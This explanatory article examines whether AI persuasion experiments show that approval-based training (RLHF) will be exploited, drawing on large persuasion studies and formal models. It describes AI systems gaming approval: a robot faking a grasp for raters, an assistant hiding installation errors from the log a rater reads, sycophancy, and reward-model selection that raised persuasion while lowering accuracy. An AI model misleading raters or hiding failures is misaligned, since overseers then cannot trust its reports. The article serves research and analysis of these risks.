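# Whether AI persuasion experiments are valid evidence that approval-based training will be exploited

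## What approval ratings and persuasion experiments measure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text and then learn to answer people. Much of the second stage relies on people's reactions to the answers. Approval-based training rewards a model for responses that people rate highly or prefer, either using their ratings directly or using a second model that predicts them. Approval here means a favourable rating or choice of a response, whatever the reason for it. A persuasion experiment is a randomized study that measures how far a message from a model, or a conversation with one, changes what people say they believe. Some people read large effects in these experiments as a warning about approval-based training, while others doubt that the experiments have much bearing on it.

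### How approval-based training works

Approval-based training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. One early project used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Developers then usually discard how strong the preference was and keep only the choice of A or B.

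People cannot judge every response a model writes during training, so the next step is to build a reward model: a model that learns to predict a human reaction and whose score then stands in for the person. In the most common version, the reward model gives each response a score *s*, and training adjusts the scores until the following formula fits people's recorded choices as closely as possible:

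P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores to calculate the chance that people will prefer one to the other. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick the response over others, but it doesn't show that the response is correct. Lambert points out that people will still choose a response when every one in the comparison is incorrect.

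The last step uses an optimizer, a process that searches for outputs that score high on a measure. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model can drift into writing bad text that scores well, because the score is only an imperfect measure of quality. A simpler optimizer, best-of-n selection, generates n responses and uses the one with the highest score. The amount of human data can be modest. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

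*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that are easily confused: whether a response is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimizes only the score, and developers hope that correctness and human ratings will improve with it. Exploiting approval means raising approval without a matching rise in the quality that approval is meant to indicate.

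### Whose approval it is

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and the companies that buy it write long instructions covering priorities and corner cases. Ordinary users have no instructions to follow. They give feedback on their own conversations when they feel like it, and usually they don't give any.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests training on the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can give to its messages. About 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one to end a conversation warmly. They seldom leave one on a refusal, even when refusing was right. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version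 with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone also became more bubbly, and its average helpfulness score fell, as measured by a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. With too much weight on hearts, the model could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Another team at Meta relied much less on user reactions. For the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward, because signals from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The team tried five user signals and kept two, the thumbs up and whether the user continued talking within ten minutes, and used those only to select training examples. They also filtered out annotator comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or number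 of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to score responses by those features. The annotators were paid to rank responses by how *engaging* they were. Paid raters judge what their instructions ask for, which may not include accuracy.

### How much training still uses human ratings

Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies, but published recipes show a general move towards cheaper sources. He estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and one from an AI judge less than a cent.

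Automatic checks have taken over a large part of the work. A computer can run a program's tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. Where no such check exists, an AI judge can apply a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. (In Lambert's example, a request for museum exhibits, one criterion is that the response name exactly five artifacts.) *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on these two kinds of reward a standard stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of the chipmaker NVIDIA's open models, describes a single stage of training on checkable rewards that covered chat and safety as well as coding, mathematics and search.

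Human ratings are still used alongside this, often indirectly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an AI judge, trained on human preference data, that compares every pair of responses to a prompt. The prompts for this stage came partly from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. This is still approval-based training by the definition above, but through a learned predictor. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a specialist "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF to chat in ways people like. Its developers collected new preference data for it.

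OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.) The weight on approval differs a great deal from one product to the next. It is the main reward for Meta's social characters and one of many components for the NVIDIA models. Any claim about what approval-based training will do to "AI models" has to account for these differences.

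### How a persuasion experiment works

Persuasion experiments use a fairly simple design that is older than chatbots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it with 76,977 adults in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant received one political issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and wrote a few words on why they held that view. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same three statements again.

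The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final answers, adjusted for where people started. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the control group ends at 51 and the other group at 60. The effect is nine percentage points rather than ten, because the control group moved one point without a persuasive conversation. People in that group might have shifted because they answered twice or had to explain themselves. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, only the conversation should make the groups differ on average.

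A percentage point here is one step on the 0-to-100 scale, not one person in a hundred changing sides. An average effect of nine points could mean that everyone moved nine points, or that a tenth of people moved ninety and the rest did not move.

Researchers usually also randomize other things, such as which model a participant talks to and how it argues. The Hackenburg study compared eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, a plain-language summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study. The control group's task also varies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched a video unrelated to politics, while other participants talked to a chatbot or, on one issue, watched a short clip of a human advocate. Experiments can also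 measure actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, attached each issue to a real UK petition.

### The two procedures side by side

| | Approval-based training | Persuasion experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The person's task | Choose the better of two responses, score one, or click a reaction | State an opinion, have a conversation, state the opinion again |
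| The model's instructions | Usually just the user's own request | Win the person over to a stance that the researchers picked |
| What goes on record | A verdict on the response | Movement in opinion on the issue, compared with a control group |
| Does a correct answer exist? | Often, as in mathematics or code; for a poem, no | For a political stance, usually not, though single claims can be true or false |

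The second row matters most. In a persuasion experiment, the model's task is to change someone's mind, whereas in approval-based training it is answering a request and will learn to persuade people only if that happens to raise its score. Training also uses the ratings to update the model, while researchers normally just analyze the opinion changes. One study can collect both measures, and Hackenburg and colleagues also asked their participants to rate the conversation.

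### Construct validity and two kinds of belief

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the thing it is taken to measure. Psychologists call that thing the construct and what they can observe the indicator. In a persuasion experiment, the construct is a person's opinion and the indicator is a number from 0 to 100. The number can change when the opinion hasn't, for example if a participant shifts it out of politeness to the chatbot.

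Approval ratings are meant to measure the quality of a response, but raters may not agree on what quality is. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether annotators' ratings reflect real preferences, gives the example of the word "helpful". One annotator may read it as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own reading consistently. Some raters are also inconsistent with themselves. In PRISM, a public set of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, about a fifth, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In an extreme case, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on separate occasions, though a greeting gives a rater little to judge. Scores in the other four-fifths of the pairs were closer,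 and the paper accepts that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. The ratings therefore contain some information, but how much depends on what people are rating.

The 0-to-100 scale may be a valid measure of a person's view of rent control but provide no information about what they thought of the chatbot. So it helps to separate two kinds of belief. *Belief about the topic* is what a person thinks about the issue under discussion, such as whether rent control is a good policy. *Belief about the response* is what they think of the AI's output, such as whether its answer is correct. A tenant can find a reply against rent control clear and accurate and still support rent control.

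A belief about a response is sometimes nearly the same as a belief about its subject. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's answer with an argument for it. The evaluators had three minutes to state their confidence that the model was right, in steps from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. This confidence is a belief about the response, but anyone who accepts the model's answer about a story also accepts a claim about the story. It is much easier to approve of a response that argues for a political stance without adopting the stance. A thumbs up doesn't directly record either kind of belief.

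The table below crosses approval with change in belief about the topic. The examples are invented.

| | Belief about the topic changes | Belief about the topic stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | A woman who always rinses cooked pasta reads that the starch helps sauce to stick. She decides to stop rinsing and clicks thumbs up. | A man asks for a birthday message for his sister, likes what he gets and clicks thumbs up. |
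| **No approval** | A man sure that his old car is worth repairing sees the costs added up and concludes that it isn't. The lecturing tone annoys him, and he clicks thumbs down. | A woman asks whether her bus runs on Sundays, gets the timetable for another city and clicks thumbs down. |

A click records whether a user approved of a reply. A persuasion experiment estimates how much replies change people's minds, averaged over many people. Neither shows whether the approval was deserved, and approval can be exploited whether or not the user's mind changes. A reply might earn a thumbs up by persuading a user of something false about pasta, or by praising a clumsy message that the user wrote and already liked.

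## The argument from persuasiveness to exploited approval, and the objection

Getting from persuasive models to exploited approval takes several steps, and different people have defended different ones. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models can change what people believe, and they are getting better at it.
2. People who rate responses make predictable mistakes, so some responses win more approval than they deserve.
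3. Approval-based training rewards a model for producing those responses, just as it rewards it for producing good ones.
4. As models improve, misleading a rater becomes easier relative to doing the task well.
5. Therefore, approval-based training will produce models that exploit approval.

Premise 1 has the most direct evidence. In his AI research newsletter, Clark (2026, *Import AI 462*) describes experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers.

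Eliezer Yudkowsky defended premise 2 in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, on the website of his research institute, MIRI. He called raters' errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable". Regularity matters because random mistakes mostly cancel out in a large data set. An image classifier can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as no single wrong label is as common as the right one. But if raters consistently favour confident answers, collecting more ratings only teaches the reward model to favour them more precisely. To predict raters' choices accurately, the model has to predict their mistakes too. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful enough system trained to maximize ratings would kill the people giving them. That conclusion depends on much more than premise 2, including the system's ability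 to deceive, corrupt or replace its raters.

The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* contains a version of premise 3, predicting that developers who train naively on customer feedback will get systems that tell people what they want to hear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that do research. It argues that reviewers penalize the mistakes they notice, so optimization leaves mostly the ones they are least likely to catch.

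Premise 4 came up in a dispute about whether AI could take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Alignment MVP*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed that people don't have to solve the whole problem themselves if they can build a system that helps find better solutions. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he added that people could then concentrate on evaluating the work, which he thinks is a lot easier than producing it. Critics replied that anyone who selects proposals for looking good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Suppose, they argued, that 2^200 possible documents would look to a reviewer like good proposals, but only 2^100 of those would work. Someone picking among them at random would find a working proposal about once in 2^100 attempts.

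Defenders of Leike's plan answered that the same counting argument would also discredit human researchers, who don't write at random either. They agreed that tricking a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short. But they expected good work to become easier than trickery fairly soon in a long review where well-informed critics look for flaws. The risk of being tricked therefore depends heavily on how much checking each response gets, and is much higher for a rater with three minutes than for a panel with a month.

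The dispute also showed that premise 4 is ambiguous. It could mean that it is easier for anyone, human or machine, to fool a reviewer than to do good work, or that AI systems will be unusually good at persuasion compared with their skill at the task. Persuasion experiments are relevant mainly to the second reading, and only if someone also measures skill at the task.

### Ability, incentive and outcome

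Someone who warns that models will exploit approval could be making any of three claims. The first is that a model can produce responses that win more approval than they deserve. The second is that training gives those responses higher scores than honest alternatives. The third is that training has already made a model exploit approval more than it did before.

A model can have the ability without the incentive. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 7. They give an honest but incomplete answer a 5, a bluff that they don't notice a 6, and a bluff that they catch a 1. If bluffs succeed with probability p, their average score is:

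6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p

This is higher than 5 only if p is above 0.8. A model whose bluffs work 75% of the time averages 4.75 and would score higher by being honest. At 85% it averages 5.25, and training will push it towards bluffing. A small gain in ability can therefore reverse the incentive, so a weaker model's honesty is only limited reassurance about a stronger one.

A model may also never learn to exploit approval, even if training would reward it for doing so. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes tries, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour may keep it from adopting an unfamiliar tactic.

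These claims need different tests. Researchers can test ability by instructing a model to mislead raters and counting how often it succeeds. They can test incentives by giving raters or a reward model a misleading response alongside a sound one and seeing which scores higher. Testing outcomes requires comparing a model before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did when they counted how often evaluators accepted wrong answers. Persuasion experiments come closest to testing ability, but they measure how well a model can move opinion on a topic when told to.

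### Approval without persuasion, and persuasion without approval

Critics who doubt that the experiments matter here argue that changing people's beliefs about a topic is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning their approval.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a good example of the first part. It describes an early form of approval-based training that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried on simulated robots and video games. The system learned to do a backflip after a person made about 900 choices between pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour.

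A robot being trained to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp on the screen, and the raters approved of it because they falsely believed that the hand was holding the object. But a persuasion experiment would have had nothing to measure, because the robot couldn't use language and there was no topic for the raters to change their minds about.

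All three claims were true of this robot. It could win undeserved approval, the training rewarded it for doing so, and it learned to do it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. The fix was simple, but someone first had to notice that the hand was empty.

The other part of the objection is that people can be persuaded and still disapprove, like the man with the old car, who changed his mind and clicked thumbs down. Winning approval and changing minds may even conflict. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that training on naive customer feedback will produce systems that reinforce people's current beliefs. A model trained that way would exploit approval, since people would rate it highly for agreeing with their mistakes, but it would change very few minds.

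The same essay describes how training for persuasion would differ from approval-based training. A developer could pay people to talk to a model and report their opinions afterwards, then use those opinions as the reward. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations. The signal would be imperfect because, as *Risks from AI persuasion* points out, stated beliefs may differ from real ones, but the training would reward belief change directly.

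### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The robot's trick worked because the raters could see the scene from only one angle. Chatbot users often have a similarly limited view. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web can click thumbs up on the answer without seeing the pages it came from. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of what approval-based training does when raters have only a partial view.

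In their model, an AI system acts, and a rater sees only part of what happens. From that part the rater forms a belief about what the system probably did, and prefers whichever of two runs has the higher expected value under that belief. Each run therefore has two values. The true value, G, is how good the run was by the rater's own standards. The apparent value, G_obs, is how good the rater expects it to have been. The researchers define two errors:

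overestimate = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimate = max(0, G − G_obs)

If a run is worth 3 but appears to be worth 7, the overestimate is 4 and the underestimate is 0. The researchers average these errors over everything the system does, then compare the system with an ideal one that gets the highest possible true value. A system shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimate and average apparent value are both higher than the ideal system's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate and true value are both lower than the ideal system's.

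In Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explains both with childhood housework. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because the room looks cleaner than it is. If the child instead takes a detour through the living room so that the parents see the broom, that is overjustification. The parents get a more accurate idea of how much cleaning is going on, but the cleaning takes longer and the child keeps walking in front of the television.

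Lang and colleagues proved that a system trained perfectly on such ratings must show at least one of the two faults, unless the best-looking behaviour is also truly best or the ideal behaviour also looks best. Their proof uses the fact that average apparent value minus average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the ideal system to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value. This difference therefore increases, which requires the overestimate to rise, the underestimate to fall, or both.

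In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. The numbers below are invented, but the structure is the paper's. Half of all installations succeed, and a success is worth 10. A failure is worth −4 if the user can see the error, and −5 if the assistant hides it, because the user then has more trouble fixing it. When the log has no message, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0, and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. A hidden failure therefore appears to the rater to be worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

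| | Errors visible | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True value of a failure | −4 | −5 |
| Apparent value of a failure | −4 | −1 |
| Average true value, all installations | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average apparent value, all installations | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on ratings favours hiding the errors, because doing so scores 4.5 rather than 3, although the user ends up worse off. The incentive would disappear if the rater thought that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 80% of the time, because hiding errors would then look worse than showing them. When the researchers ran their own version with a simulated rater, the trained system stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

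A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. In another example, the log normally shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so the rater suspects that the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to prove it did the work by printing a long log that the user would rather not see.

Lang and colleagues also tried a training method that accounts for what the rater can't see. In three of four simulated cases, it found the best behaviour where ordinary training did not, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to separate good behaviour from bad. The method also requires knowing what the rater believes, which nobody knows precisely for real people.

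This supports the first part of the objection. The rater's beliefs are about whether the software works, so approval can diverge from quality without anyone changing their view of a topic. With overjustification, the rater need not be deceived. The result describes the end point of perfect training, though, and doesn't predict how large the loss will be for a real chatbot. The rater in the model also cares only about the true outcome, which leaves out people who like a compliment even though they know it is empty.

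### A shared skill

Defenders of the argument can reasonably answer the objection by saying that persuasion and undeserved approval may both depend on predicting how people will react to a text. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the point that if you can simulate someone accurately, you can try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that work, which makes persuasion an optimization problem. The same procedure would work for approval, with the predicted rating as the target instead of the predicted opinion. Rising persuasion scores would then be an early sign that models could exploit raters if they were rewarded for it.

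There are reasons to be careful with this argument. The writer who described the procedure doubts that choosing arguments is a large part of persuasion, and thinks that extraordinarily persuasive people do something subtler. In the experiments Clark describes, human debaters coached with the AI's help matched it once the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human writing speed. The researchers concluded that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster, which a model could do without being especially good at reading people.

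Predicting reactions is also useful for honest work. Explaining a mortgage well, for example, requires guessing which part the reader will misunderstand. A model could use this skill to mislead or to help, and we can't infer from a persuasion score alone which use training will reward. The shared-skill answer therefore supports the claim about ability but not the claims about incentives and outcomes.

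A system can also exploit approval without persuasive skill. Emmons says in Filan's interview that he and his colleagues deliberately defined deceptive inflation so that it requires neither an intention to deceive nor an understanding of the rater. Trial and error is enough, as with the robot hand, which started with random movements and kept whatever the raters liked.

If the objection is right that high persuasion scores are weak evidence that a model will exploit approval, low scores also do little to rule it out. A developer whose chatbot barely changed anyone's opinion on tax policy would still have to check whether users were approving of wrong answers about their own tax returns.

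### Picking the best of twelve

How far training on approval would also train persuasion depends on the correlation between approval and belief change across a model's possible replies, which persuasion experiments don't usually report. Suppose a model writes 12 candidate replies to the same message. A reply's approval is the average rating people would give it, and its belief change is how far it would move people towards a particular view. The correlation between the two across the 12 candidates is r, which is positive if the better-liked replies tend to be more persuasive and negative if they tend to be less so.

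Suppose that approval and belief change follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and call them A and B. Then:

B = rA + √(1 − r²) × Z

Here Z is the part of belief change unrelated to approval, and its average is zero. Best-of-n selection with n = 12 picks the reply with the highest A. The highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises approval by that amount on average. Selection doesn't affect the average of Z, so it shifts average belief change by 1.63r standard deviations. The last column below assumes that one standard deviation of belief change is two points on a 0-to-100 scale.

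| r | Rise in approval | Change in persuasive effect | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 SD | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.63 SD | +0.49 SD | +1.0 |
| −0.3 | 1.63 SD | −0.49 SD | −1.0 |

Approval rises by the same amount in every row. Picking the best-liked reply also makes the model more persuasive when r = 0.3, but less persuasive when r = −0.3. r might be negative if people prefer replies that agree with them.

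We can't tell from a rise in average persuasiveness which row we are in. Suppose an older model's replies move people by three points on average, and a newer model's replies each move them six points more, for an average of nine. That increase doesn't change r, the correlation across replies between approval and persuasion. If r is −0.3, choosing the best-liked reply would lower the older model's effect from three points to two and the newer model's from nine to eight. If r is 0.3, it would raise them to four and ten.

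Comparing models doesn't solve this. Newer models could be both better liked and more persuasive than older ones, which would produce a positive correlation across models even if the best-liked replies from each model were its least persuasive. To estimate r, researchers need to measure ratings and belief change for many replies to the same message.

Whether training exploits approval depends on what happens to quality, so even a perfect estimate of r would not settle the question. If approval and quality have correlation q, and the same assumptions hold, picking the best-liked of 12 replies raises quality by 1.63q. With q = 0.9, quality rises nearly as much as approval, and a positive r might just mean that people like good arguments and find them convincing. With q = −0.1, replies get slightly worse as their ratings rise, and this could happen at r = 0, with no effect on anyone's opinions.

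Both correlations may also shift under strong optimization, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model. A correlation measured among its early replies may not hold for later ones. Early in training, a model might gain approval mainly by writing more clearly, which could also make it more persuasive. Once its replies are all clear, the easiest way to gain more approval might be to agree with people, and r could turn negative.

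Rare replies can cause a problem even if the model stays the same. Suppose that r is zero among ordinary replies, but one reply in 1,000 contains a convincing invented statistic that raises both approval and belief change by four standard deviations. Over all replies, the correlation is only about 0.016, which most studies would report as no relationship. Only about one in 84 sets of 12 replies contains such a reply, so picking the best of 12 hardly ever selects one. Picking the best of 1,000 selects one a little over half the time, and belief change rises by about two standard deviations on average. The formula, using r = 0.016, predicts a rise of only 0.05 standard deviations.

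## The large political persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026

In the example of the 12 candidate replies, a developer picked the one that people would like best. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar with real people in their 2025 study, but they picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind. Like approval-based training, this optimizes for a human reaction. The study shows how well a model can learn to predict such a reaction from past conversations, and what happens to accuracy when nobody rewards it. Because the reaction was belief change, the study can't directly show what happens when a developer rewards approval.

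### A reward model that predicts belief change

The 2025 study had 42,357 participants in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Some took part in more than one, so the total across the experiments was 76,977. They talked to 19 models about 707 political positions.

To build the reward model, the researchers used 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had tried to persuade someone. They knew each person's opinion before and after the conversation. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person's opinion would move. In new conversations, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This method changed only which reply was chosen, not the model that wrote the replies.

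The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They tested both methods on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Without either method, these models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
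|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (indistinguishable from zero) | +4.89 points |

Choosing the replies predicted to change beliefs the most made the conversations about a third more persuasive. The small Llama model's effect rose from roughly six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

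To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model with web search rate each factual claim from 0 to 100, counting anything above 50 as accurate. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The reward model had learned only from changes in opinion, so nothing in its training directly favored accurate replies, and the share of accurate claims fell by about two percentage points. This resembles exploited approval, with belief change in place of approval, because the rewarded reaction rose while accuracy, which was not rewarded, fell. However, the fall was small, and imitation raised accuracy by more than twice as much.

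With commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, choosing replies added only 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so there is less to gain by choosing among them. Reinforcement learning would change the replies themselves, so the small gain is weak evidence of what training on the same reward would do.

### More claims, less accuracy

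The most persuasive models tended to be the ones that made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Of the eight strategies they tested, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

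The number of claims doesn't fully explain the reward model's success. On the Llama models, using it to choose replies added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not hold for individual replies, but the reward model probably also selected for something else, such as facts that suited the particular conversation.

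False claims seem to have been a side effect of making many claims, not a source of persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase. Accuracy can still suffer, because if people respond to the number of claims and don't check them, a model can persuade them more by adding claims that are less likely to be true. The same could happen with approval if raters like detailed answers more than they dislike errors in the details.

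### Two versions of GPT-4o

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. They treated the two as equal in scale and different only in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The newer version moved opinions 3.50 points further. For comparison, they estimate that using ten times as much computing power in initial training would add 1.59 points. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower.

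The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions of GPT-4o they tested. Approval-based training might explain why one was more persuasive, especially since OpenAI withdrew another GPT-4o update the following month because it flattered users. But OpenAI might also have added examples of long, detailed answers or improved how well the model follows instructions, and either could have made the model more persuasive in this experiment without any reward for approval.

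Some evidence supports the second possibility. When the researchers told the March version to argue with facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other strategies. Its claims were accurate 62% of the time with that instruction and 78% without it. The instruction had less effect on the August version. A model that responds more strongly to an instruction to supply facts will look both more persuasive and less accurate in these conversations.

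The accuracy figures also come from conversations in which the model was trying to persuade someone. They don't show whether the March version gave worse answers to ordinary questions, which is the relevant test of whether approval is being exploited.

To attribute the change to approval, researchers would need two versions trained identically from the same starting point except for the weight on approval. They would also need to know whether people rated the new version more highly. If approval didn't rise, the new version can't have been exploiting it more than the old one.

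### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the contest with debaters and canvassers that Clark's newsletter describes. Participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. On political issues, the AI models used the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study.

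The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

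| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Next, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This coaching led them to make about 50% more claims. Their effect on opinion rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

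The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made its replies both shorter and slower. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. When they held it to about 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own length and speed, the estimated difference in persuasion was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of claims the AI made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, their separate effects are unknown.

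The conversations changed behaviour as well as survey answers. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain these increases. The effects on opinion faded, however. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Fading matters a great deal for elections but much less for approval-based training, because people usually rate a response soon after reading it.

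Participants also rated their conversation partners from 0 to 100, so the slowed-down AI provides a rare measure of how the same randomized change affected both ratings and persuasion. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points. Ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points, enjoyment by 6, and feeling understood by 7, but the AI seemed more human.

This apparent positive correlation between approval and persuasion comes from comparing two ways of running a model, not several replies to the same message. A wait of a minute and a half could lower people's enjoyment whatever the reply contained. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility, when discussing the donation experiment, that people give high ratings partly because they feel convinced. Persuasion would then be raising approval, rather than the two simply sharing a cause.

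Participants were poor at detecting inaccurate claims, which is more worrying for approval-based training than the size of the effects on opinion. Their answers when asked whether their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A reward model trained on those feelings would have little tendency to score true claims above false ones.

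The researchers didn't randomize accuracy, so other differences between conversations may have affected these correlations. The participants had also come to have a conversation, whereas a paid rater may have the time and instructions to look things up. The finding fits premise 2 of the argument, that raters make predictable mistakes, but it applies best to people who judge a reply without checking it, as many ordinary users who click thumbs up probably do.

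### Preference optimization without anyone's preferences

Developers can train a model without a separate reward model by using preference optimization, which trains it directly on pairs of responses with one marked as better. In approval-based training, the marks come from people's choices. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used preference optimization to try to make a model more persuasive.

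The researchers trained a small Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, so that it would stop refusing requests to write persuasively. In the second stage, the model learned to imitate persuasive arguments, and the third stage was preference optimization. They then gave 835 Americans texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each person read texts written by the model after one of the three stages, texts written by GPT-4, or neutral texts.

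The imitation stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added only 0.03, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

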